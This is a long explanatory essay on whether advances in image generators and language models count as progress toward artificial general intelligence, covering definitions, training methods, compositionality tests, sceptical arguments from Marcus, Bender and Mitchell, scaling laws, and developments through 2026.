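# Does Progress in Image and Language Models Bear on Artificial General Intelligence?

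## The dispute and the terms it uses

The dispute over whether AI that makes pictures or converses counts as progress toward artificial general intelligence (AGI) took its present form in the spring of 2022. AGI means AI that matches people across the range of intellectual tasks, including new ones. In April, OpenAI, an American company founded to build AGI, presented DALL-E 2, an image generator (a neural network that produces a picture from a written description).

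OpenAI announced DALL·E 2 on Twitter on 6 April. Futurism's *Group of Zebras Playing Poker* described some of the sample pictures, including an astronaut riding a horse in space and a koala dunking a basketball. At first only a limited number of trusted users could try the system; OpenAI's web page *DALL·E 2* dates the wider beta release to July. Most people who formed an opinion that spring therefore based it on pictures that somebody else had chosen.

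The company's leaders tied the pictures to AGI almost at once. Gary Marcus, a cognitive psychologist and probably the best-known critic of the claim that such systems lead to AGI, wrote that spring in *Horse rides astronaut* that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, tweeted "AGI is gonna be wild" 45 minutes after the announcement. Altman was more measured in *DALL•E 2*, a blog post from the same day. He wrote that the system seemed to "understand" concepts and their relations (the quotation marks are his), and imagined a later "AI office worker" that would take requests in ordinary language. Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist, gave a reason for building picture models in Axios' *This new AI can create realistic images from your text commands* (2022). He said that the world is more than text, so networks with a humanlike grasp of it "need to master the visual world".

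Critics asked whether a picture generator was a step toward AGI. In *A very preliminary analysis of DALL-E 2*, Marcus, Davis and Aaronson (2022) tested DALL-E 2 on fourteen deliberately hard captions. They called the visual quality stunning but thought it reasonable to question whether the system was progress on common sense, comprehension and reliability, which they believed a truly general AI would need.

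### Narrow AI and AGI

Narrow AI is a system built or trained for one task or a small family of tasks, such as a chess program. The field's pioneers in the 1950s and 1960s did not need the phrase, because most of them were aiming at the whole of human intelligence. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell traced the contrast between narrow AI and AGI to the late 1990s and early 2000s. IBM's Deep Blue had beaten the world chess champion, and some researchers felt that their colleagues had settled for mastering single games. They used the term AGI to call for a return to the original goal. Joanna Bryson, who worked in AI at the time, remembered the term as "a pejorative" that marked everyone else's work as trivial. She also pointed out that much of this work, including game-playing, later helped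 to advance machine intelligence.

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel recalled in *Who coined the term “AGI”?* that around 2002 he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book with the working title "Real AI", which he thought too controversial. He asked friends for alternatives, and Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Mark Gubrud had already used the phrase in a 1997 article on future technology. Goertzel (2007) credited the term "narrow AI" to the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who was then contrasting it with "strong AI". Goertzel avoided "strong AI" because its natural opposite, "weak AI", seemed too dismissive of a machine that played chess as well as Deep Blue, and because philosophers already used "strong AI" for a thesis about whether machines have minds.

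Wang and Goertzel's introduction to a volume on the field gives the clearest account of what the term AGI was coined to describe. They treat intelligence as a general-purpose capability that is not confined to a narrow set of problems and that includes the ability to generalise to fundamentally new areas. Most of the later argument depends on this ability to generalise, because a system could do a thousand tasks and still fall short if it had to be trained on each of them. Goertzel conceded that no real intelligence is totally general, so the difference between narrow and general intelligence is one of degree. Exact definitions of AGI still vary widely.

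Image generators are hard to classify in this scheme. Producing images sounds like a narrow task, but they can do it for nearly any subject a person can describe. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists them under "general-purpose AI", its term for systems that learn from large amounts of data and can perform a variety of tasks. That category is much wider than AGI, and the similar names cause a lot of confusion.

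### How a language model learns

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict text. The network consists of layers of simple units, and each connection between units has a weight, a number that represents its strength. Training means adjusting these weights.

In the first stage, pre-training, developers feed the network passages from an enormous collection of text. At each point the network assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word). The training program then computes a penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of 0.5 gives a penalty of about 0.7, and a probability of 0.01 gives about 4.6. The program adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the penalty. Over billions or trillions of examples, and weeks or months on tens of thousands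 of chips or more, the network learns spelling, grammar, facts and styles of argument without anyone writing them in by hand, because all of these help predict the next token.

The result is a "base model", which continues text well but answers questions unreliably. In post-training, developers make it usable by training it further on examples of good responses and then applying reinforcement learning, which rewards some outputs and penalises others. The reward may come from people's preferences between answers. For mathematics and programming, it can come from an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests. Developers also train models to write out intermediate steps before answering, called a chain of thought, and let them use more computation on hard questions.

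According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, improvements since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from computation at the time of use, while earlier ones came largely from bigger models and more data. This makes some older arguments out of date. "It only predicts the next word" was a fair summary of how GPT-3, OpenAI's text generator of 2020, had learned. Current models still produce text one token at a time, but much of their training rewards them for correct answers rather than for resembling text on the internet.

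### How an image generator learns

The usual method for pictures is diffusion. Developers collect pictures with captions and spoil each picture with random noise, like the static on an untuned television, in a known proportion:

noisy picture = √a × picture + √(1 − a) × noise

When *a* is close to 1, the picture is nearly clean, and when *a* is close to 0, it is almost entirely noise. The network receives the noisy picture, the noise level and the caption, and estimates the noise. Because the training program added that noise, it can compare the estimate with the actual noise and adjust the weights to reduce the error. As *How Diffusion Models Memorize* (2025) explains, developers often run this process on a compressed version of the picture to save computation.

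To make a new picture the program runs this backwards. It starts from pure static, asks the network which part is noise, removes a little, and repeats until a picture is left. The caption steers each step, and most systems strengthen the steering with a trick called classifier-free guidance. The network makes two estimates, one with the caption and one without, and the program exaggerates the difference between them. *How Much To Guide* (2025) gives the rule, which in words is:

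estimate used = estimate without caption + *w* × (estimate with caption − estimate without caption)

With *w* at 1 the caption has its ordinary influence. Higher values push the picture harder toward whatever the network associates with the words.

This procedure does not require the network to work out the grammar of a caption. The network learns to use word order only as far as doing so improves its noise estimates on the training pictures. If those pictures show people riding horses but never the reverse, it needs little more from a caption than the words "horse", "riding" and "astronaut", in any order.

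Text prediction and diffusion were developed separately, but recent systems often combine them. *UniGRPO* (2026) describes two ways to do this inside one network. Developers can convert images into tokens, so that the model predicts pieces of an image just as it predicts pieces of text (as in Chameleon and Emu3), or they can train the network on both next-token prediction and noise removal (as in Transfusion). In a looser arrangement, which *Does Understanding Inform Generation in Unified Multimodal Models?* (2025) calls "shallow fusion", a model that handles both images and text processes the request, then passes its internal representation to a separate diffusion network. Qwen-Image works this way. Models that rely on diffusion throughout give high visual fidelity but are slow and weaker at step-by-step reasoning, according to *Illuminating Unified Multimodal Model for Free-form Interleaved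 Text-Image Generation* (2026). In the argument about AGI, a failure in a 2022 image generator can't be assumed to apply to a 2026 system that also produces images, because the part that handles language may be quite different.

### Compositionality: the horse and the astronaut

Compositionality means building the meaning of a whole from its parts and their arrangement. "Horse rides astronaut" and "astronaut rides horse" contain the same three words but describe different scenes. Marcus told Fortune (2022) that people do this: "We put together meanings from the order of words." Someone with this ability can understand an unfamiliar sentence about an unfamiliar situation, which is why it matters so much to a debate about generality.

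The example comes from his essay on Imagen, an image generator that Google presented in May 2022. Imagen drew an astronaut riding a horse very well, but when asked for a horse riding an astronaut, it failed in all four attempts that Marcus reproduced. Other researchers defended it, suggesting that the training pictures might be at fault or that the system might have enough common sense to reject an absurd request. Then Behnam Neyshabur, a scientist at Google, found a wording that produced the picture. Marcus argued that since Imagen could draw the scene, the problem had to be in how it connected language to images, and that its success with the astronaut on top looked more like keyword matching than understanding.

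The first half of that inference is sound, but four pictures are too few to support the second. A system that gave word order some weight, but gave more to what it had usually seen, would also fail on the short caption and succeed on a more explicit one. Axios had reported a similar problem with DALL-E 2, which struggled with captions that went against expectations from its training, such as a big mouse chasing a small lion. Marcus had no access to Imagen and acknowledged that he was working from "tea leaves". So the example shows that these systems did not reliably follow word order in 2022. People went on to dispute whether the systems lacked compositionality altogether or had a weak form of it that more training might strengthen.

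### Three questions that run together

Much of the dispute comes from treating three questions as one: what a single output shows about artificial general intelligence, what the method behind it shows, and what the rate of improvement shows.

A single output is weaker evidence of a model's ability than it seems. Marcus recalled Clever Hans, the horse that appeared to do arithmetic but was picking up unintended cues from its master about when to stop stamping. A striking picture may also have several explanations, and the mundane one is often correct. The same caution should apply to failures. When Marcus, in *It's like déjà vu all over again*, later tried the horse and astronaut prompt on Google's Gemini, he eventually got one correct picture out of three. An enthusiast or a critic could post only the pictures that supported their view. How much the failures matter depends on the purpose,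 as Marcus and colleagues had said of DALL-E 2. An illustrator can choose the best of ten pictures, whereas a safety-critical application needs a far higher standard.

The question about method is whether a system built and trained in this way has, or could acquire, what general intelligence requires. Marcus argued that image generators of the time handled a caption as a string of words, with no step that recovered its grammatical structure. The psychologist Steven Pinker, in *Will future deep learning models with more parameters and trained on more*, distinguished working unlike a mind from being unable to do what a mind does. A model's blunders may be good evidence that the human language faculty works differently, but an artificial system can equal or exceed a natural one by other means, as aeroplanes do.

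People who agree about what a model's pictures show can still disagree about how fast the models will improve. The blogger Scott Alexander looked at the botched details in DALL-E 2's pictures and expected such problems "to go away with a few months of future research". A reader called Vitor asked how he could be so confident, since the failures seemed to be "the very heart of the issue", a sign that the system lacked an internal model of the world. Alexander was arguing from a trend and Vitor from a mechanism, so neither had really answered the other. Astral Codex Ten's *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months* records the exchange, which grew into a wager.

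Rapid improvement in AI is not necessarily progress toward general intelligence. Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, noted that people had hailed Deep Blue, IBM's question-answering system Watson and GPT-3 each as a step toward something larger. She revived the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus's term "first-step fallacy" for the assumption that all AI work lies on one continuum with general intelligence at the end, so that any advance brings it nearer. Dreyfus's brother Stuart compared this to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress toward the moon. The comparison is a warning and proves nothing about any particular system. Someone who thinks neural networks are on the right continuum can accept it and argue that this case is different, but would then need some evidence that abilities gained on one task carry over to others.

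### The three views

The sceptical view is that impressive generated outputs are no evidence of progress toward AGI. The progress view is that advances in neural networks, including generative models, are progress toward AGI. The different-route view is that these advances are real, but AGI needs methods that current models lack.

The labels fit arguments better than people. Marcus, for example, has argued for the sceptical view about particular pictures, but his later complaint in an interview with Leah Hoffmann that "we are not on the best path right now" belongs with the different-route view. Some people go further than the progress view as stated here. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* reports a commentary in *Nature* by Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, who argue that by reasonable standards generally intelligent artificial systems already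 exist.

AI systems have changed a great deal since the astronaut and the horse. As of December 2026, the leading models work as agents, which means they carry out a task over many steps with tools such as a browser or a code editor. They often complete software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. Reasoning systems solved International Mathematical Olympiad problems at gold-medal level in 2025, and in 2026 AI proved conjectures that had been open for decades. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* records that reasoning systems can still fail by producing irrelevant or repetitive chains of thought.

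## The case that viral images and chat say nothing about general intelligence

The sceptical view does not depend on the pictures being poor. Most of its holders readily call the outputs impressive. What they deny is that being impressed tells anyone whether a system has general ability. No single author sets out the whole argument, but pieced together from several it runs like this:

1. A system trained on an enormous amount of human writing and human pictures can produce fluent text and convincing images by matching patterns in that material, without any general ability to understand or reason about the world.
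2. People read understanding into fluent output whether or not any lies behind it.
3. A pattern-matcher would therefore impress people about as much as a system with general ability would.
4. An observation is evidence for a claim only if it is more likely when the claim is true than when it is false.
5. So the fact that an output impresses people is no evidence of general ability.

A system can perform well by matching patterns. Mitchell describes "shortcut learning", in which a network learns statistical associations that give correct answers for the wrong reasons, and fails where those associations no longer hold. In Scientific American's *Artificial General Intelligence Is Not as Imminent as You Might Think*, Marcus gave the example of a Tesla on autopilot that drove toward a worker carrying a stop sign and slowed only when the driver intervened. He inferred from the car's behaviour that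 it could recognise people, and stop signs in their usual places, but could not cope with a person holding one. His explanation fits Mitchell's description of shortcut learning.

People were ready to see minds in machines long before these systems existed. Mitchell told Benjamin Riley, in *Reflections on AI from Melanie Mitchell, thinking human* (2026), that the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum worried in the 1960s and 1970s that people would treat programs as human and trust them too much. *Generative A.I. is fun. Just don't assume it will lead to AGI* (Kahn, 2022) mentions a more recent case, in which Google's chatbot LaMDA convinced one of the company's own researchers that it was sentient. Marcus told Kahn that language models seem good enough to fool people into thinking they have human abilities, but then fail in completely unexpected ways. The linguist Noam Chomsky, whom Kahn interviewed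 at the same event as Marcus, compared the models to snowploughs. He didn't object to people using them, but thought them mostly worthless as objects of scientific interest.

### Marcus's three questions

Marcus applied the argument to images later in 2022, just after Scott Alexander had treated better image generators as a sign of progress toward general intelligence. In *Form, function, and the giant gulf*, Marcus asked three questions about systems such as DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion.

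He thought the systems could clearly generate high-quality images, and that only highly trained human artists could do better. They matched images to words well for some captions and badly for others. For him, the whole issue of AGI rested on whether they understood the world that the images represent, in a way that they could reason with and act on. He wrote that a system that turned sentences into pictures in a spectacular but unreliable way might revolutionise art and still not "represent progress towards general intelligence".

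Marcus had despaired of finding a way to test this kind of understanding. Pictures of impossible scenes are a poor test, because nobody can say what the correct picture would look like, and a strange result might pass for deliberate surrealism. A conversation with the philosopher David Chalmers gave him the idea of asking about the parts of ordinary objects and what they are for. He asked Stable Diffusion to sketch a person and colour the parts that hold things purple, and in ten tries he counted one very marginal success. He also asked for a white bike with the parts that you push with your feet in orange, a bicycle with labels on the parts that roll on the ground, and a white bicycle with no wheels. All of these failed, and the system had trouble even with a white bicycle with green wheels. He concluded that a system that did not know what wheels are, or what they are for, could hardly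 be a major advance toward artificial intelligence.

The tests are ingenious, but they do not distinguish a failure to understand the world from a failure to understand the caption. The green wheels are the clearest example. Their caption doesn't involve what wheels do, so the system most likely could not attach a colour to the right part of the picture. The same fault would ruin the purple hands, whatever the system had learned about hands. Marcus had argued a few months earlier that Imagen's trouble with the horse and the astronaut came from the connection between language and images. If that connection is broken, a wrong picture is weak evidence about what the rest of the network represents. His answer to the third question was therefore less well supported than his answers to the other two.

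### The fourteen captions of 2022

OpenAI has long since replaced DALL-E 2, but the test of it that Marcus ran with the computer scientists Ernest Davis and Scott Aaronson is still a useful example of how a sceptic can gather evidence fairly. They used the default settings, generated ten images for each caption and reported what was wrong with the bad ones. They also ran three candidate captions through Google's image search to see how easily such pictures turned up, then dropped two and altered the third.

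For five of the fourteen captions, at least one of the ten images fully matched the description, but no caption had all ten images match. The table gives some of the results.

| Scene requested | What the ten images showed |
|---|---|
| A red basketball with flowers, in front of a blue one with a similar pattern | One correct image |
| A red ball on a blue pyramid, the pyramid behind a car, the car above a toaster | None correct |
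| Lincoln touching his toes while Washington does chin-ups | None correct; two showed Lincoln and apparently none showed Washington |
| An elephant behind a tree, trunk on one side and back legs on the other | One correct image |
| An old man talking to his parents | None showed two even older people |
| A couple in evening wear in a downpour, with no umbrellas | Six correct as photographs, five as oil paintings |
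| Someone paying for a coin-sized pizza with a pizza-sized coin | No giant coin |

When a caption named only two or three objects, DALL-E 2 usually included them all but often got the relationships between them wrong, roughly as one would expect from keyword matching. Marcus and colleagues also pointed to Winoground, a larger test in which models must match pictures to captions that use the same words in a different order. None of the models tested did significantly better than chance, including CLIP, on which DALL-E 2 was partly based.

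The system did succeed at two things that Marcus and colleagues had expected to be difficult. It drew a maple tree in January without leaves, though the caption did not mention leaves, and it kept to an unusual view from above. They admitted that they could not easily assess generalisation (doing well on cases that differ from those seen in training), because OpenAI had published no details of the training set.

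Ten images per caption is a small sample. When the three reran the umbrella caption, probably with the same wording as the oil painting version, they got two correct images instead of the five they had just got. A single success, like the elephant, could easily be luck. The test supports the conclusion that DALL-E 2 handled relations between objects badly and unreliably, but not the stronger claim that the system had learned only which objects go with which words.

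### The octopus on the cable

In 2020, the linguist Emily Bender and the computational linguist Alexander Koller turned the claim about patterns into an argument of principle. They defined form as anything observable in language, such as marks on a page or bytes in a file. They defined meaning as a relation between form and something outside language. This relation is a set of pairs (*e*, *i*), where *e* is an expression and *i* is the communicative intent, what a speaker wants to achieve by using it. A system trained only on text receives a vast number of expressions but none of the intents behind them.

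In their thought experiment, two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an undersea cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and cannot see the islands, but it is very good at finding statistical patterns, and after listening long enough it can predict how B will answer A. It then cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place.

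The octopus handles small talk well because it has heard plenty of it. Then A invents a coconut catapult, sends B instructions for building one, and asks what B thinks. The octopus has never seen a coconut and could not build the catapult, but it has noticed how B usually reacts to A's inventions. It sends warm congratulations, and A is satisfied. Bender and Koller argue that A supplies the meaning. Later, a bear attacks A, who has only some sticks and urgently asks for help making a weapon. The octopus doesn't know what the words refer to and has no similar exchange to copy, so it cannot help, and A can tell it is not B. Bender and Koller conclude that a system trained only on form has no way to learn meaning.

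The story resembles John Searle's Chinese room, in which a man who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following a rule book. In his Scientific American essay, Marcus similarly imagined an extraterrestrial who studies people only by their shadows on the ground and never looks up to see the sun.

The octopus story contains two claims, which have held up differently. One is a prediction about behaviour, that the octopus will be useless when something new happens. The octopus had only two people's chatter to learn from, whereas language models learn from text that includes survival manuals and accounts of bear attacks, and current chatbots give sensible answers to requests like A's. Bender and Koller expected the objection that more text would help, and replied that people can always come up with a new situation. That is true, but the question then becomes how new a situation has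 to be before a given model fails.

The other claim is about meaning itself. If meaning is by definition a link to something outside language, then a system trained only on language lacks it, and no performance could show otherwise. But a system could lack meaning in Bender and Koller's sense and still match what people can do, so their argument is a better reason not to say that a system "understands" than to deny progress toward AGI.

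The octopus argument also applies only to models trained on text alone. Bender and Koller allowed that other kinds of data could change the result, and image generators learn from pictures paired with captions. Rewarding a language model when its program runs correctly also connects text to something other than text. The argument therefore applies poorly to viral pictures, and less well to the chatbots of 2026 than to those of 2020.

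### First steps, and Mitchell's four fallacies

A sceptic who grants that these models have some real ability can still doubt that it leads to general intelligence, citing Hubert Dreyfus's first-step fallacy. The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel coined the term when AI was young. Dreyfus objected that calling something a first step already assumes there is a last one. Early success does not guarantee reaching it, because there may be a serious obstacle ahead that no one has seen yet.

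Mitchell reports that Dreyfus thought the obstacle had always been common sense. This makes his warning more testable than the monkey comparison suggests, because an advance that clearly reduced the problem of common sense would be progress by his own standard. The leafless maple tree is a very small example of what to look for.

Her 2021 paper describes four fallacies, the first of which is the assumption that narrow and general intelligence lie on a continuum. Another is the belief that the same tasks are easy or hard for people and machines. The roboticist Hans Moravec noticed in the 1980s that the truth was closer to the reverse. It was comparatively easy to program a computer to play draughts at an adult level, but extremely difficult to give a machine the perception and movement of a one-year-old. The difficulty of a task for people is therefore a poor measure of what a machine has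 achieved by doing it. A viral picture in the style of an old master seems to show enormous talent because a machine made it in seconds, while a person would need years of training to paint it.

Mitchell took the phrase "wishful mnemonics" from the computer scientist Drew McDermott, who in 1976 mocked colleagues for naming parts of their programs "UNDERSTAND". He suggested they call such a part "G0034" and see whether they could still convince anyone that it understood. Mitchell extended the point to benchmarks. After machines beat the human score on tests with names like "reading comprehension", journalists reported that computers read better than people. But the tests covered only a limited version of the skill and often allowed shortcuts. The remaining fallacy on her list is the belief that intelligence is all in the brain. She argued that much human thought depends on having a body, and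 that nothing in psychology or neuroscience supports the idea of a pure rationality separate from emotion and culture.

These are good reasons to distrust a quick inference from a striking result, but they cannot show that the conclusion is false. One of Mitchell's examples was also soon out of date. In mid-2021 she listed conversation among the hardest challenges for machines, and conversational companions among the technologies that had proved much harder to build than expected. Within two years, millions of people were chatting with language models. She could reasonably reply that fluent chat is only part of what people do in a conversation, but the list of things that are easy for people and very hard for machines had still become shorter.

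### Whether "AGI" names anything

In *The Myth of AGI* (2025), Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna argue that the term AGI has no precise meaning and refers to no particular imminent technology. OpenAI's charter defines it by the ability to outperform people at most economically valuable work, Mark Zuckerberg has said that he has no short definition, and a leaked agreement between Microsoft and OpenAI defined it by $100 billion in profit. Hanna and Bender think that each definition suits whoever offers it, and that the promise of AGI makes a program that predicts words seem able to fix homelessness or the climate. They also describe that promise as a cover for abandoning the social contract.

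Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, makes the same case against the broader term. She argues that "AI" has never named a coherent set of technologies and was a marketing term from its first use, in a 1950s grant proposal. In her view, using one name for separate, purpose-built systems for protein folding, chess, translation and chat creates the illusion of a single thing that learns flexibly. She distinguishes three things that researchers call generalisation: doing well on held-out data, using one type of algorithm for many tasks, and building something that learns as flexibly as people do. She considers the third far more problematic.

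The complaint about definitions is fair, and it is a good reason to ask anyone who announces progress toward AGI what they mean. But it also weakens the sceptical view. If the term means nothing definite, then the claim that "this picture is no evidence of progress toward AGI" has no definite meaning either. Generality also comes in degrees, so one system can be more general than another even if nobody agrees where AGI begins. Bender's point about separate systems holds for a protein-folding program and a chess engine, but much less for frontier models, since a single one can translate, write software and prove theorems.

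### From "no proof" to "no evidence"

The numbered argument goes wrong at its third step. That a pattern-matcher *can* produce an impressive output shows that the output does not prove general ability. To show that the output is no evidence at all, a pattern-matcher would have to be just as *likely* to produce it. The standard rule for updating on evidence makes the difference plain:

odds after = odds before × (chance of the output if the system has the ability ÷ chance of the output if it lacks it)

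Following the structure of a sentence is a narrow ability. Suppose a system with this ability draws a certain unusual scene correctly 60 per cent of the time, and a keyword-matcher does so 20 per cent of the time. One correct picture then triples the odds that a system has the ability. Someone who began at 1 to 9, or 10 per cent, should move to 3 to 9, or 25 per cent. Keyword matching is still more likely, so the picture is evidence but not proof. It would be no evidence only if the two chances were equal, and the premises about pattern matching and gullible audiences do not establish that.

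A sceptic's best argument is that people choose which outputs to share, so viral ones are not a random sample. If a system draws a scene correctly with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* independent tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If a poor system succeeds 10 per cent of the time and a good one 90 per cent, the good one is nine times as likely to get the scene right on a single try. But if a user makes fifty pictures and posts the best, the poor system yields a correct one 99.5 per cent of the time and the good system practically always. A stranger who sees only the posted picture therefore learns almost nothing about which system made it. Close copies of the scene in the training data would also make the picture less informative, because they would help both systems.

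This reply is strong, and it nearly vindicates the sceptical view of a single picture in a social media feed. But people also posted their best pictures in 2021, so if the best ones improve greatly within a year, selection alone cannot easily explain the change. The reply also does not apply to tests in which somebody fixes the prompts beforehand and reports every result, as Marcus and his co-authors did. A sceptic who relies on this reply has accepted that outputs can be evidence when people collect them properly.

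A sceptic can also argue that correctly drawing a horse riding an astronaut doesn't show whether a model's ability carries over to anything else, which was the point of Marcus's question about understanding the world. Showing that would take evidence of ability across many tasks, which no picture can provide.

### Where the sceptics stand in 2026

In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's Claude models to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are spread out. The proof is 17.4 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) takes "stochastic parrots", a dismissive name for language models, from a 2021 paper by Bender and others. Aaronson meant the title ironically, and added a note saying so after some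 readers missed it. He was never as sceptical as Marcus, and in a 2022 exchange with Pinker he argued that larger models were promising. He now writes of an "age of wonders and terrors" and asks how long anything that people take for granted will last.

Marcus has not changed his mind. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, Marcus (2026) called the proof "truly, genuinely amazing" but denied that it meant AGI had arrived, because AGI would not have needed months of guidance from an exceptional mathematician. He also argued that the proof depended on Lean and more than two million lines of mathematics that people had already written in it, resources that few other fields have. Medicine and business have no equivalent way of checking an answer. He compared the proof to Deep Blue's victory at chess, which was astonishing but did not generalise to much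 else.

Marcus's best point is the one about checking. His complaint that the proof was inelegant, at some 250,000 pages, became much weaker within days, when Anthropic used Claude to cut it to 76,000 lines, as Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI #196*. The chess comparison also seems weak, because Deep Blue could only play chess, whereas Claude models also converse and write software. Nor was the Riemann proof an isolated result. Häggström (2026), in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*, recalls that OpenAI had announced 722 manuscripts in October, each solving a well-known open problem in mathematics. Most importantly, "AGI has not arrived" is a different claim from the one Marcus made in 2022, that such systems might not even be progress toward it. He has also conceded a little on reliability. Marcus (2026), in *The great Generative AI unraveling*, repeats that language models have lacked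 it, but allows that "there is an argument that things are improving", though he doubts that they will improve fast enough to justify the investment.

Mitchell's views have shifted further, though she has not adopted the opposite position. In 2021 she thought the strange errors of deep-learning systems made it clear that they did not understand their data, at least in the human sense. In Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026) she describes AI as an "alien intelligence" that works through non-human mechanisms, and argues that researchers lack adequate methods for measuring it. Her essay *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* recommends borrowing methods from psychologists who study animals and infants, because they have long had to guard against reading adult human thought into their subjects. She told Riley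 that she is now "agnostic" about whether intelligence requires a body, though she thinks having one makes learning more efficient. She also agreed that people are in many ways not very general, and attributed much of their generality to the societies they live in. She still does not think that language models have the world models (internal representations of how things are and change) or the capacity for analogy that people use to deal with novelty.

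## The case that progress in neural networks is progress toward general intelligence

MYCIN, a medical program of the 1970s, could only diagnose bacterial infections and recommend treatments. SYSTRAN could only translate, and Deep Blue could only play chess. In *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* (2023), Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig used these examples to show how AI had changed. For most of AI's history, a new ability required a new system, so success at one task was poor evidence about ability at any other.

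Image generators, chatbots, coding tools and the programs that beat champions at Go all run on neural networks. More computation or a better training method tends to improve several of them at once. Supporters of the progress view therefore treat better pictures mainly as a sign that models are also improving at text and code. They add that failures critics called fundamental kept disappearing as the models grew.

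Progress in games is weaker evidence that a bigger neural network would be enough for general intelligence. A reader of Scott Aaronson's blog pointed out that the programmers of AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that mastered chess and Go, built in the search through possible moves rather than leaving the program to discover it. AlphaZero's success therefore supports combining neural networks with search.

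### Scaling laws

Scaling means improving a model by using more parameters, data and computation without changing the basic method. Parameters are the adjustable numbers in a network, mostly its weights. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues measured how much scaling helps. They trained language models with as few as 768 parameters and as many as 1.5 billion, on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens, and recorded each model's loss, which is the average penalty for its predictions of the next token.

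The shape of the network hardly mattered. They could vary the ratio of its width to its depth by a factor of 40 with only a slight effect. Size mattered a great deal, and in a very regular way. When neither data nor training time held a model back, its loss followed a simple formula, where *N* is the number of parameters:

loss = (8.8 × 10¹³ ÷ *N*)^0.076

Increasing the number of parameters tenfold multiplies the loss by 10^−0.076, or about 0.84, a 16 per cent reduction. The table shows this calculation for three model sizes. Its last column converts the loss to a probability, the geometric mean over all tokens.

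| Parameters | Predicted loss | Typical probability given to the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 2.38 | 9 per cent |
| 10 billion | 1.99 | 14 per cent |
| 100 billion | 1.67 | 19 per cent |

The second and third rows are for models larger than any that Kaplan and colleagues tested. Developers used the formula in this way to predict how well a larger model would perform before paying for it. The formula also implies that halving the loss by adding parameters alone would take about 9,000 times as many. Kaplan and colleagues saw no sign of the trend flattening at the upper end of their range, but noted that it had to flatten before the loss reached zero.

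They also tested the models on books, Wikipedia and other text that differed from the training data. The loss was higher on this text by a roughly constant amount, and it fell as the loss on text like the training data fell. This is evidence that gains carry over to new material, although the task was always to predict text.

Kaplan and colleagues concluded that someone with ten times the computation should make the model about 5.4 times larger and use only 1.9 times as much data. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) connects this advice with the building of very large models such as GPT-3. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind revised the advice, finding that parameters and data should grow at about the same rate, so that ten times the computation calls for roughly 3.2 times as much of each. Their model Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens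 of training text, outperformed DeepMind's Gopher, which used about the same computation but had four times the parameters and far less data. Their formula for a model's prediction error also includes a constant term that scaling can't reduce, because nobody can predict with certainty what a person will write next.

### Why a lower loss is not an ability

People want language models for what they can do, and a formula that predicts a model's loss does not predict whether the model can do arithmetic or plan a journey. The loss is an average over all tokens, most of which have nothing to do with reasoning.

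Agüera y Arcas and Norvig describe a finding by Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo that explains part of the gap. On a test of five-digit arithmetic, small models get every answer wrong, then at some size the scores rise sharply, as if the skill had suddenly appeared. With partial credit for correct digits, the improvement is gradual. Suppose a model has the same probability of getting each digit of a five-digit answer right, independently of the others. If that probability is 50 per cent, it gets the whole answer right 3 per cent of the time. At 80 per cent per digit, the figure is 33 per cent, and at 95 per cent, it is 77 per cent.

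A very low score may hide real improvement, so a model's complete failure at a task is weaker evidence against its method than it seems. But a long task needs many correct steps in a row, so a model can also improve steadily for years and still be too unreliable to use.

The computer scientist Boaz Barak raised the matter of cost in a comment on Aaronson's blog. Graphs of ability against size nearly always put size on a logarithmic scale, so a model ten times bigger is usually only somewhat better. He estimated that a model 100 times bigger would cost 10,000 times as much to train, which follows if data has to grow in proportion to parameters, as Hoffmann's team had found.

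### The bitter lesson

The best-known historical argument for the progress view comes from "The Bitter Lesson", a short 2019 essay by Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning. Sutton saw the same pattern repeat over seventy years of AI research. Researchers built their own understanding of a problem into a program, which was satisfying and helped at first. Then progress stalled, and a more general method that could use growing computing power overtook theirs.

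In chess, the winning approach relied on massive search, which disappointed researchers who had tried to encode how human masters think. The same happened in Go about twenty years later, with learning added. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems built on knowledge of words and the vocal tract, and deep learning then relied even less on such knowledge. Sutton concluded that search and learning are the two methods that keep improving as computation grows, and that researchers should build systems that can make their own discoveries instead of building in what humans have already discovered.

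If Sutton is right, an image generator's lack of a built-in grammar or a hand-made model of the world is not a serious defect. But his lesson is about which methods perform best, and the best method may still fall short of general intelligence. The lesson also does not single out language models, which learn from what people have already written. Sutton later came to doubt that they were the right route.

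### Shallow and deep patterns

Marcus granted that each GPT model was better than the last, but he argued that the underlying problem remained, because they had no model of the world and were only matching longer and longer sequences of words. In his 2022 reply, Scott Alexander did not deny that the models were matching patterns, but suggested that people do it too.

Alexander proposed that a brain begins by predicting simple patterns, then builds layers of abstraction to predict them better, until some of the layers behave like logic. On this account, very deep pattern matching amounts to having a world model, so a system could have a partial one, or have one only some of the time.

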